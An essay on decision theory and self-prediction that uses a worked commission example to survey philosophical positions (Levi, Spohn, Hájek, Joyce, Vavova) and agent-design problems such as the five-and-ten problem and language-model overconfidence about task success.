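# Whether planning agents must predict their own future actions

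## The question and a decision that turns on it

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person or a program. An agent that plans chooses what to do now partly in light of what it will do later. A student enrols in a course because she means to attend it, and a chess program plays a move because of the moves it can make afterward. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences should guide choice, has no agreed account of how a planning agent should regard its own later actions. The agent might treat them as things it chooses now, as events it forecasts like the weather, or as matters its plan has already settled. Philosophers and economists have argued about this since at least the 1970s, and programmers face a version of the question whenever they write software that looks more than one step ahead.

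Suppose someone offers an agent a commission. If the agent accepts and finishes the work, it earns 10. If it accepts and then abandons the work, it loses 5. If it declines, it gets 0. Write p for the probability that the agent, having accepted, will finish. Accepting is then worth, on average,

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is above zero only if p exceeds 1/3. An agent that finishes nine commissions in ten should take this one, since accepting is worth 8.5 to it. An agent that finishes one in five should turn it down, since accepting is worth −2.

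It is less clear how the agent should treat p. It might forecast p from its record. It might reason that finishing is part of its plan, set p to 1 and value the commission at 10. Or it might have no figure for p, only habits from past commissions that incline it to accept or decline. These approaches can lead to opposite decisions. If the agent has finished one commission in five, it declines if it forecasts from that record and accepts if it counts on its plan.

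### The commission as a tree

Decision theorists draw problems that unfold over time as trees. At a choice node, which diagrams usually show as a square, the agent picks the branch. At a chance node, usually a circle, something other than the agent's choice picks it, and the branches carry probabilities that sum to 1. The commission has two stages, and there are two ways to draw the later one:

```
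[accept or decline?]
   |-- decline:  0
   |-- accept --> [finish or abandon?]
                     |-- finish:   +10
                     |-- abandon:   -5

[accept or decline?]
   |-- decline:  0
   |-- accept --> (does the agent finish?)
                     |-- yes, probability p:      +10
                     |-- no, probability 1 - p:    -5
```

The payoffs are the same whether stage 2 is a choice node or a chance node. With a choice node, the agent can trace the best path, which is to accept and then finish, and expect 10. With a chance node, it can only compare 0 with 15p − 5 at stage 1. Much of the dispute about planning and self-prediction is over which kind of node belongs at stage 2.

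The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the same contrast with Ulysses, who must decide whether to have his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens. If he assumes that every path is open to him, he lists three acts: be tied, sail free and stay with the Sirens, or sail free and go home. The third comes out best. If he considers what the song will do to him, he lists only two acts, be tied or sail free. He then treats his later choice as a state of the world, like the weather, and gives staying with the Sirens a probability of 1, so being tied comes out best.

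Moral philosophers discuss a case much like the commission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes Professor Procrastinate, a character from a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. A student asks the professor to review a paper. Agreeing and doing the review would be best, declining second best, and agreeing and then not doing it worst. If she agrees, she will not do it. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree because she could do the review, while actualists hold that she ought to decline because she would not. The example stipulates what the professor would do, which amounts to fixing p at 0, and the dispute is over what she ought to do given that fact. The planning question is a prior one, about how an agent should arrive at a value for p, or whether it needs one.

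### Terms

An option is an action the agent can choose now. At stage 1 the agent's options are to accept or decline, and finishing becomes an option only after it accepts. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Philosophers often tie credences to betting, as Rabinowicz does in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*. On this approach, if a bet pays 200 when an event happens, someone equally willing to buy or sell it for 90 has a credence of 90/200, or 0.45, in that event. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the payoffs measure everything the agent cares about, the expected utility of accepting is 15p − 5. A self-prediction is a belief or credence about one's own actions that treats them as matters of fact rather than choice.

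A plan is a stored specification of later actions, meant to guide them, such as "accept, then work every morning until the piece is done". A policy is broader because it gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation the agent may meet. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's task and its history of observations and actions to a distribution over its next action. Some plans are fixed sequences (open-loop), while a closed-loop policy lets later steps depend on what the agent observes.

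A world model predicts what happens in the environment after an action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any approximation, within a bounded error, of the probabilities that an action will take the environment from one state to the next. In the commission, it might predict how long the work takes and whether the client pays on delivery.

A self-model predicts the agent's own actions or performance. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical treatment of agents that reason about themselves as part of the world, the self-model is a probability for the agent's next action given its history. A policy is the same kind of mathematical object, and Zhu points out that one can read a policy as an "action model". But the policy is used to produce the action and the self-model to predict it, and the two can disagree.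 For example, an agent's policy may abandon four commissions in five while its self-model assigns a probability of 0.9 to finishing each one.

### Three questions inside "will I finish?"

An agent can ask about the choice it is making now, the choices it will make later, and whether its efforts will succeed. People arguing about one of these questions often shift to making claims about another.

According to the crowding-out thesis, an agent weighing whether to accept cannot, or should not, have a credence that it will accept. The agent could still calculate 15p − 5 without assigning any probability to its present options, because p is the probability of finishing after accepting, not of accepting.

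Later choices look different, and *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) shows why with the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His answer about today is an order she can bill him for, while his answer about tomorrow only reports what he expects. If he turns out to be wrong, she may complain, but she can't charge him.

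Isaac Levi, one of the main defenders of the crowding-out thesis, accepted this difference. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi allows that an agent at stage 1 may well have credences about how it will choose at stage 2, because the stage-2 options are not yet available to it. But Wolfgang Spohn, its other leading defender, seems to have considered extending the thesis to future actions. That extension would fit poorly with ordinary experience. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that people make plans for their future actions without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

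An agent can be certain that it will keep working and still doubt that the work will succeed. Suppose that a failed attempt costs 5, just as abandonment does. Then p is the product of q, the probability that the agent keeps working, and s, the probability that the work succeeds if the agent keeps working. Let s be 0.8. An agent that forecasts q = 0.4 gets p = 0.32, just under 1/3, and declines. An agent that takes its plan to settle whether it will keep working sets q = 1, gets p = 0.8 and values the commission at 7. If s is instead 0.3, both agents should decline, because resolve can raise q but not s, and p stays below 1/3 even with q = 1.

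Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) put language models in a similar position in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offering them a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A success paid $1 and a failure cost $1, so accepting made sense only when the chance of success exceeded one half. A model that accepted had to attempt the task immediately and could not back out later, so its estimate concerned only s. The models overestimated their chances of success. Their decisions to accept or decline roughly maximised expected utility given those estimates, so their poor choices came from the estimates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports overconfidence on multi-step tasks as well. Both findings concern how well models know their own abilities. A model could judge its abilities badly and still predict accurately whether it will stick with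 a task, or the other way round.

### Explicit and implicit forecasts

Some agents forecast explicitly, meaning that they represent the later action itself and assign it a probability. An agent that has stored p = 0.2 can reuse it when circumstances change. If the client cuts the penalty for abandonment from 5 to 2, the agent recalculates the value of accepting as 10(0.2) − 2(0.8) = 0.4, and accepts.

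Other agents forecast their own actions only implicitly. Their behaviour, or some number they store, depends on how they will act later, but they don't represent the later action separately. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) distinguish predictive models from predictive representations in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. An agent can run a predictive model forward to answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time. A predictive representation stores the answers to a few questions, which is quicker but less flexible. The most common example is a value estimate, which gives the reward the agent can expect from here on if it follows its current policy. The estimate includes an implicit self-forecast because the policy determines how the agent will act.

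Suppose an agent has accepted many commissions, finished one in five, and kept a running average of its payoff from accepting. The average settles near −2. The agent has stored no probability of finishing. Anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate it as (−2 + 5)/15 = 0.2, but the agent itself may be unable to. When the penalty drops to 2, the stored −2 is out of date. The agent keeps declining, so it gathers no experience that would correct the figure.

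Value estimates also differ in which later behaviour they assume. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Carvalho and colleagues describe, the agent moves its estimate for an action toward the reward it received plus the estimated value of the best next action, even if it then takes a different one. Once the agent has learned the reward for finishing, it will come to value accepting at 10, since finishing is the best action at stage 2. This does no harm if the agent also uses these estimates to choose its action at stage 2. If something else intervenes there, such as random exploration or a fault, the estimate for accepting assumes the agent will act better than it actually does.

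A policy can also hold information implicitly. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can compute an approximate world model from its policy alone. The outsider repeatedly gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Because the agent is competent, its first move shows which way is more likely to work, and the outsider can estimate the transition probabilities from enough of these choices. The error is at most the square root of 2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)), where P is the true probability of a transition, n the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its failure rate relative to an ideal agent. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an ideal agent with n = 51, the estimate is off by no more than 0.1. An outsider can recover nothing useful from an agent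 that aims only at the next state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

The theorem concerns the environment, not the agent's own later choices, and an outsider's ability to compute something from a policy does not mean that the agent uses it. One could similarly try to infer p in the commission example by raising the penalty c from zero until the agent stops accepting. An agent that maximises expected utility switches where p = c/(10 + c), so one that stops at c = 2.5 behaves as if its p were 0.2. But a larger penalty also gives the agent more reason to finish, so the test may change the p it is meant to measure.

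### Four views

Four positions recur in the literature. They answer different questions, so a person can consistently hold more than one.

- An agent deliberating about an option cannot, or should not, assign a probability to taking it.
- An agent may have credences about its present options while it deliberates, as Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, maintains, and on some accounts it needs them.
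- An agent should treat its later choices as events to forecast, and choose among its present options in the light of that forecast.
- An agent that has adopted a plan may count on the plan's later steps because it has adopted them, without first forecasting whether it will carry them out.

Levi, for example, ruled out predicting the present choice but allowed predictions of later ones. On his view, an agent offered the commission could have a credence that it would finish if it accepted, but no credence that it would accept.

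## The view that one cannot predict the choice one is making

The crowding-out thesis has a weak and a strong version. In Rabinowicz's wording, the weak thesis holds that an agent in a situation of choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero," to his options, and the strong thesis holds that he "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them. An agent that is certain it will accept the commission, while supposedly still deciding, violates both theses, whereas a credence of 0.7 in accepting would violate only the strong one.

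Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, endorsed the strong thesis but thought this version of the weak thesis went too far, because a probability of 0 is not the same as impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but it is still logically possible that it never does. Levi called something a serious possibility for an agent if it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. His weak thesis is that a deliberating agent should regard each of its options as a serious possibility. The correction matters mainly when there are infinitely many options, such as the points on a dial, since each point may have probability 0 even though the agent could still pick it.

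Both theses allow conditional predictions. An agent may think that it would probably accept if the client doubled the fee. Rabinowicz also describes a milder reading of both theses, on which a person can switch between deliberating and predicting but cannot use the prediction while deliberating. He reports a doubt from the philosopher Howard Sobel. If someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we will probably do, we find that we already have an opinion, and it would be odd if the question had created it.

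### Probabilities with no work to do

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gave the simplest argument for the strong thesis. To choose between acts, an agent needs to know what it expects to result from each and how much it would like those results. In the commission, the probability a that the agent will accept plays no part in this, so the agent should make the same choice whether a is 0.1 or 0.9. An observer also could not work out a from the agent's choices or preferences. Spohn thought a decision model should contain only attitudes that show up in choices and preferences, so he concluded that no adequate model contains probabilities for acts.

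He used "act" to mean something completely under the agent's control in the model. Walking across town can be an act in a model that leaves out anything that could get in the way. If the model represents each step separately, the agent can have a probability for completing the walk, and it no longer counts as an act. Similarly, if the model includes the chance of abandoning the work, accepting the commission is an act but accepting and finishing it is not.

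People do seem to assign probabilities to their own acts. Spohn, for example, remarked that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took this as a forecast about circumstances: it probably won't be warmer than 20 degrees, nobody will offer him 1,000 marks to wear shorts, and shorts won't suddenly come into fashion. He thought the remark was out of place once he had to decide whether to put the shorts on.

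His ban spreads to anything that depends on the act. Suppose an agent thinks the client will be pleased with probability 0.8 if it accepts and 0.2 if it declines. If it also has an overall credence of 0.5 that the client will be pleased, anyone can calculate that

a = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5.

So an agent who has no credence about whether she will accept cannot have an overall credence about the client's mood either. Spohn accepted this consequence, while Hájek counts such gaps among the main drawbacks of the thesis.

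Rabinowicz replies that a useless credence may still be harmless. Yesterday the agent may have had good evidence about what it would choose today. Starting to deliberate gives it no reason to doubt that evidence, so it is unclear why the credence should disappear. Hájek, borrowing from Edward Elliott, compares such credences to an agent's preferences between events it cannot influence. In standard decision theory those preferences play no part in the agent's choices, but nobody concludes that people don't care whether it rains. Both critics also think that act probabilities have uses, for instance in deciding which options deserve attention. Spohn told Rabinowicz that such uses belong to a theory of how deliberation unfolds, which decision theory was never meant to be.

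The decision theorist James Joyce accepts Spohn's premise but rejects his conclusion. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Joyce says that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he argues that act probabilities "wash out" when an agent calculates expected utilities, so having them creates no danger of committing the fallacy and there is no need to forbid them. This reply to Spohn seems right. Spohn gave a good reason to leave the probability of an act out of the calculation of its value, but that does not show that a deliberating agent has no such probability.

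### Betting on one's own act

Spohn's other argument relies on the link between credences and bets. One bet might cost 10 and pay 15, and another might cost 4 and pay 6, so that the ratio of price to payout is 2/3 in both. If both bets are on rain, an agent should take both when its credence in rain is above 2/3 and neither when it is below. With a credence of 0.7, for example, the first bet has an expected gain of 0.7 × 15 − 10 = 0.5 and the second 0.7 × 6 − 4 = 0.2.

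Rabinowicz applies these numbers to bets on the agent's own act. Suppose the agent can do A or B, and A is worth 4 less than B. Winning the first bet brings a gain of 5, so doing A and winning the bet is worth 1 more than doing B. Winning the second brings a gain of only 2, so A is still worth 2 less than B. The agent should therefore take the first bet and refuse the second, even though the odds are the same. The decision depends on the size of the gain, so no ratio of price to payout marks the point at which the agent becomes willing to bet on A. If a credence simply is such a ratio, the agent has no credence that it will do A.

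Rabinowicz objects that the bet is worth taking only if the agent is very sure it will then do A. Let A be worth 0 and B be worth 4, and let r be the probability that the agent does A after taking the first bet. With the bet, it ends up with 5 if it does A and 4 − 10 = −6 if it does B. Taking the bet is then worth 5r − 6(1 − r) = 11r − 6, which is more than the 4 it could get from B without the bet only if r is above 10/11. An agent could be this sure because it is certain of its own rationality. But if it is also able to work out which act is rational, then it is certain what it will do, which contradicts the weak thesis. Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would then depend on denying the weak one.

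Rabinowicz then repairs the argument so that it no longer requires certainty. Offering an agent a bet on A gives it a new reason to do A, which changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. But this argument proves too much, because a bet today on whether someone will go running tomorrow also gives her a reason to run, and few people want to say that she can have no credence about tomorrow's run. One could imagine that she forgets the bet right after placing it, so that it won't affect her motives tomorrow, but an agent betting on its present choice has no time to forget.

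Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but he denies that it therefore has no credences. Hájek gives a good example of why this doesn't follow. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the confidence it was meant to measure, but he was still confident before anyone mentioned it.

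There may even be a kind of bet that does not affect the agent's motives. Rabinowicz imagines an agent that commits itself to a bet on A at a stated price without knowing whether the other party will make it buy or sell the bet. The commitment gives it no reason to favour or avoid A. Suppose its credence in A is 0.6 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 6, buying and selling are both worth 0 on average. At 7 it would lose 1 on average as the buyer, and at 5 it would lose 1 on average as the seller. If it judges the commitment by the worse of the two sides, it agrees only at 6, the price that matches its credence. Rabinowicz admits that agents rarely know so little about what the other party wants, so the bet helps make sense of act probabilities but is hardly a way to measure them.

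### Levi's argument that norms would have nothing to rule out

Levi also started from bets, but he treated the bet and the act as a single decision. Take the agent that finishes nine commissions in ten, for which accepting is worth 8.5. Someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if it accepts the commission, at a price of 0.99. It now has four options:

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
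| Accepts the commission | 8.51 | 8.50 |
| Declines the commission | −0.99 | 0 |

Accepting and betting is best at any price below 1, so the agent's betting rate is 1 for accepting and 0 for declining. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will accept, and by the weak thesis declining is then no longer one of its options. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, so a principle such as "maximise expected utility" would never have anything to rule out. Levi thought that principles of choice must sometimes exclude something the agent could have chosen, so he gave up the assumption that a deliberating agent has credences about its options.

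Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he is not willing to accelerate. Likewise, an agent that doubts it will accept the commission may not want to pay 0.99 to win 1.

Levi replies that the doubt does not arise in his case, because the agent controls the bet and the act together. If it considered the bet alone, with no control over whether it accepted the commission, it could have a credence about accepting. But then it would not be deliberating about whether to accept, as the crowding-out thesis would lead one to expect.

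Levi is right about the case he describes, but the price in that case reflects the agent's preference for accepting and is little evidence of what the agent believes. Levi himself says that a betting rate found this way does not reveal a degree of belief. He argues only that if betting rates were credences, the principles of choice would be empty.

The difficulty is plainer when accepting and declining are equally good and the agent may bet on only one of them. Rabinowicz points out that, by Levi's method, the agent should be willing to pay up to the full payout for either bet, which would make it certain of accepting and also certain of declining. Levi replies that no rational agent would pay full price for both bets, and that a tie does not settle what it should pay for either. But Rabinowicz had stipulated that the agent could place only one bet. Since the agent can place either bet and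 then perform the matching act, either is worth taking at any price below its payout. Levi's method therefore does settle the price, and that price cannot be the agent's credence.

Hájek challenges other steps in the argument. He argues that rational agents need not be certain that they are rational, since their evidence about themselves is rarely that good. Even an agent that is certain it will choose the best option may not yet know which option that is. Until it has worked out 15p − 5, it can be unsure whether it will accept. An ideal agent that saw the answer immediately would have no need to deliberate. Hájek also disputes Levi's sense of "available". A diner who is certain she will order red wine can still order white, so white remains available to her, and she can still use a principle of choice to judge it worse.

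By 2007 Levi was defending a more modest conclusion than some of his critics had attributed to him. He wrote that an agent could coherently assign probabilities to its options while deliberating, but that these would be "a useless epiphenomenon", because the agent could not use them to calculate expected values without making the principles of choice vacuous. This concession brings his position close to Spohn's first argument, and his position relies on the view that the purpose of credences is to calculate expected values. Hájek thinks their main purpose is to express uncertainty, in which case a credence's uselessness in choosing is no reason to give it up.

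### How "what will I do?" turns into "what should I do?"

Liu and Price defend the thesis without relying on bets. They build on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of transparency, a feature of how people know their own minds. A person asked whether she believes it is raining normally answers by checking the weather, not by examining her own mind. Moran thinks the same holds for action. A person asked what she is going to do now treats this as a question about what she should do. She considers what there is most reason to do, and she knows what she will do because she has decided.

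After a week of wrong forecasts about the next day's toast, the bed-and-breakfast owner loses patience and asks the guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. If Moran is right, a guest who is still deciding can only understand the second question as a repeat of the first. He could instead predict his order from his past orders, but then he would have stopped deciding.

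Some obstacles to self-prediction depend only on the details of how an agent works. Liu and Price imagine a robot that makes random choices by unplugging its own processor and tossing it like a coin. It cannot estimate the result during the toss, but a second processor would solve the problem. They think the obstacle posed by transparency does not depend on such details. The guest could carry a phone that predicts his breakfast orders very accurately, but he would still have to order, and he, not the phone, would be responsible for what he ordered. The phone is no more part of the agent, in the sense that matters to Moran, than the owner is.

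Hájek asked why an agent should lack a credence that onlookers can have, when it knows its own inclinations better than they do. Liu and Price answer that the agent's advantage is that it can settle the matter by deciding. They allow a credence that expresses a half-formed intention, such as leaning toward toast, and rule out only a credence that the agent bases on evidence about itself while it is deliberating. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) presents a similar account, in which a decision is a view of one's own future that rests on practical reasons. On this account, people may rely on their own agency without first establishing that they tend to do what they decide, until something shows that they can't rely on it.

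Liu and Price also argue that much of the dispute is verbal. Deliberating agents obviously have credences about their options if a "credence" can be a number that the agent stored before deliberating and no longer uses, or if the guest and his phone together count as one "agent". The word "deliberation" causes the most confusion. Joyce uses it for the whole process in which tentative intentions form and change, and he counts those intentions as beliefs about what one will do. Levi means only the weighing of options, and Joyce agrees that act probabilities should play no part in that.

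This dissolves most of the disagreement between Joyce and Levi, but it leaves open what agents should do when their record gives them good reason to expect to fail.

### Vavova's version

Vavova takes up that problem in *Deliberation and prediction*. She thinks Hájek defeated an implausible form of the thesis and overlooked a better one, which she draws from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. Suppose a woman is thinking of running a marathon, which means months of training, and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will follow through would go against her evidence, but she can hardly make a sincere resolution while believing she probably won't. Yet people in much the same position marry, give up smoking and start difficult careers.

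Vavova compares a runner who is likely to give up her training with one who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Vavova argues that the runners themselves should see their chances differently, because sticking to the training is up to the first runner, whereas the second has no control over the lottery. If the first runner treats giving up as bad luck that may befall her, she is mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake may bring about the failure she expects.

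In the form Vavova finds most plausible, the thesis is that an agent should not treat what is up to it as if it were not. This is compatible with self-prediction being possible and with a deliberating agent having credences about its options. The agent can also still use evidence from past behavior. For example, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid trying during a stressful month. Vavova calls this view "deliberation complicates prediction". *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends a similar middle position, rejecting a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation but holding that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do keeps some independent weight even for people who fall short of that.

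Vavova leaves open what credence the marathon runner should have. She suggests that the runner could accept that the objective chance is 30% and still be more confident than that, because the outcome is up to her. She also suggests that the record is weaker evidence about a free choice than about a lottery, so the runner should be less sure of the 30% figure. Which credence an agent adopts can change what it does. If an agent will keep working on the commission with probability 0.3, and the work is certain to succeed if it does, then accepting is worth 15 × 0.3 − 5 = −0.5 and it should decline. If it may raise its credence to 0.4 because finishing is up to it, accepting is worth 1. Vavova's view includes no rule for how far the agent may raise its credence, so it does not settle whether the agent should accept.

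Vavova's cases also differ from Levi's. Entering a marathon takes a moment, but training for it involves months of later choices, which Levi had no objection to predicting. Vavova herself says that the problem does not arise for easy choices, such as which wine to order. Her argument gives agents a reason to be careful when predicting whether they will persevere, but little support for the claim that an agent cannot predict the choice it is making now.

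### When a program is certain of its own act

Attempts to specify exactly how a reasoning program should decide give a better reason to worry about predicting a present choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) surveys the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. One is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should obviously take the ten, but it can read its own source code and so may be able to work out what it will do.

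An agent that reasons with probabilities cannot evaluate the alternative if it is certain which act it will take. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an act divides the probability of both together by the probability of the act. For an act the agent is certain it won't take, this is 0/0. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the consequences of an action are likewise undefined if the agent's self-model assigns that action a probability of zero.

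An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse than get stuck. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that works roughly like this:

```
search for proofs of statements of the form
   "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y"
if a proof turns up with x greater than y:   take the 5
otherwise:                                   take the 10
```

If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though it does so only if it can prove that taking the 5 gets it more than taking the 10. To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

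1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent eventually finds it and, because 5 is greater than 0, takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent does not take the 10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own code.
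5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Every step is logically correct, so further thought won't reveal a mistake. The agent has proved that it would get nothing from the 10, and this statement is true only because the agent takes the 5.

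This version treats the two bills differently because the 10 is the default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs of what taking each bill would yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the better bill. In the simple setting, it takes the 10. But replacing the payout rule with an equivalent one that is harder to predict can make the shortest proof spurious again.

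Demski and Garrabrant show that adopting the weak thesis as a design rule, by making sure the agent is never quite certain of its act, is not enough to avoid these problems. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right has a positive probability, so its expected value is well defined. But the agent associates going right with being broken, expects it to end badly, and keeps going left for that reason alone.

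They consider a stronger remedy, in which the agent occasionally takes each action without being able to predict when. For example, it could switch to a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it is about to do. It can then learn from experience what taking the 10 pays. This works in many cases, but an unpredictable act may have different consequences from the same act done as a habit. A security guard who steals once, at random, may escape punishment because the theft was a freak event, but an employer who can tell that an applicant steals as a matter of policy won't hire him.

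People do not seem to have this trouble. Someone who is certain she will take the ten dollars can still see that taking the five would leave her with five. She may think she would have to be blind to take the five, but she still takes the ten. Certainty about one's own act is therefore not enough to cause the failure, which arises when an agent infers an alternative's outcome from the fact that it won't choose that alternative. A forum reply to the problem, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, similarly argues that an agent should not infer what an option is worth from the fact of choosing it.

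Spohn's preferred decision model meets that condition, because each act comes with its own probabilities for outcomes, however likely the agent is to perform it. Rabinowicz likewise allows that an agent might assign a probability to an outcome given an act even if it assigns the act itself a probability of zero. Such an agent could be certain of its choice and still compare the two bills correctly. But these models specify in advance what each act would lead to, whereas an agent inside the world has to work that out for itself. Demski and Garrabrant know of no general method for doing so that avoids the spurious answers.

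## The view that deliberation allows or needs probabilities for one's own options

Rejecting Spohn's and Levi's arguments does not explain why a deliberating agent would want a credence about what it is about to do. Hájek thinks the burden of proof is on those who forbid such credences, because an undecided agent is uncertain what it will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Rabinowicz broadly agrees. Joyce and the philosopher Brian Skyrms go further and give act probabilities a role in deliberation.

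### Credences that vanish and return

Suppose that on Monday an agent has a credence of 0.9 that it will accept a commission on Wednesday. Levi has no objection, because accepting is not yet one of the agent's options. On Wednesday the agent starts to deliberate, and the strong thesis implies that it no longer has this credence. Once it has decided to accept, it again has a credence, close to 1.

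Hájek points out that neither change fits conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for revising credences. By this rule, an agent that learns E and nothing else moves its credence in X to its earlier credence in X given E. If on Monday the agent's credence that it would accept the commission, given that the client is rude, was 0.5, and it then learns that the client is rude, its credence drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Conditionalizing always replaces one number with another, so it can't turn 0.9 into no credence at all. Besides, the agent learned nothing on Wednesday except that it was time to decide.

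The strong thesis also conflicts with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires an agent's present credence to equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. If the agent thinks its credence on Wednesday is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, its credence on Monday should be 0.9. If it expects to have no credence on Wednesday morning, it has nothing to average. Hájek adds that the thesis conflicts with the principle that credences should match known chances. A deliberating agent that somehow learned it had a 0.6 chance of accepting would have to adopt 0.6 as its credence, but the strong thesis forbids it from having any.

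Liu and Price reply that any reasoner that takes time to update its credences will have gaps like these. In their example, until lunch Miss Marple is 75% sure that the butler did it. She then finds new evidence and spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reports at three o'clock that she is 75% sure is wrong, because she no longer stands by that figure and has not yet reached another. If she knew in the morning how she would spend the afternoon, the Reflection Principle, taken literally, would leave her with no credence even before lunch. Liu and Price conclude that nobody should take the principle so literally.

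This is a good answer to the formal objection, but it doesn't show that deliberating agents must have the gap. Liu and Price grant that Marple might keep the 75% in memory, marked as out of date. She might also have a use for it, since the old figure is better than nothing if the constable must decide at three whether to put a guard on the butler. Marple's gap also opens because she found evidence, whereas starting to deliberate supplies none. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and explain it by transparency, the idea that for someone deciding, "what will I do?" becomes "what should I do?". Their defence of the gap therefore depends on transparency and gives transparency no extra support.

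Some of Hájek's examples concern decisions that take weeks. Someone is choosing between jobs at two universities when the dean of one raises her salary offer by $10,000. She has not decided, but it seems natural for her to become more confident that she will go there. Liu and Price can accept this if her confidence expresses a growing inclination. That reading fits less easily with another of Hájek's examples, in which an undecided diner judges that she is more likely to have red wine followed by port than a shot of petrol. She has formed no intention about the port, and her judgment may rest only on knowing what she is like.

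In another example, an agent knows a great deal about someone facing a decision and forms a credence about what that person will choose. It then discovers that it is that person. Hájek finds it odd that this discovery should eliminate the credence. Liu and Price again answer that the agent can now settle the question by deciding. But the old evidence is just as accurate when it is about the agent, and transparency gives no reason to think it has stopped being evidence.

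### How a decision supplies its own evidence

Joyce's positive account starts from control. As Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain, he separates deciding to do something from doing it. An agent regards accepting as under its control if it is certain that it will accept if it decides to, and that it won't if it decides not to. Let d be its credence that it will decide to accept. Its credence that it will accept is then

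1 × d + 0 × (1 − d) = d,

so an agent with credences about its decisions has credences about its acts as well. Joyce agrees with Spohn that these do nothing to justify an act. He thinks an agent needs them because they belong to the process that causes it to act, and because without them it could not see its acts as under its control.

Liu and Price doubt that control requires an agent to have credences about its own acts. Someone can be sure that a lamp will light if a person presses the switch without assigning any probability to someone pressing it. Frank Ramsey, who worked out the first systematic theory of subjective probability in the 1920s, thought that an agent could likewise have a degree of belief in a result given an act without a definite degree of belief in the act. His reason was that whether to act was not "an intellectual problem" for the agent. If Ramsey is right, Joyce has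 to rest his case on his own description of deliberation.

On that description, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide to accept as accepting looks better, and less confident as it looks worse. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain, and being certain amounts to having decided. This sounds like wishful thinking, because the agent's beliefs about itself follow its preferences. Joyce, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, replies that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. Unlike a belief about the weather, an agent's confidence that it will decide to accept helps bring about what it predicts. The belief is therefore evidence for itself, and the stronger it is, the more evidence the agent has.

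Joyce infers that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis and applies it only to the current choice, not to acts that depend on later deliberation. An agent considering the commission may therefore ignore how often it has accepted such offers, but not how often it has finished the work.

Self-fulfilment alone does not explain why, as Joyce claims, an agent that has not yet decided may disregard evidence about what it will do. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up, yet someone who knows that the coin is biased still has good evidence beforehand about how it will land. Liu and Price think transparency provides the reason Joyce needs.

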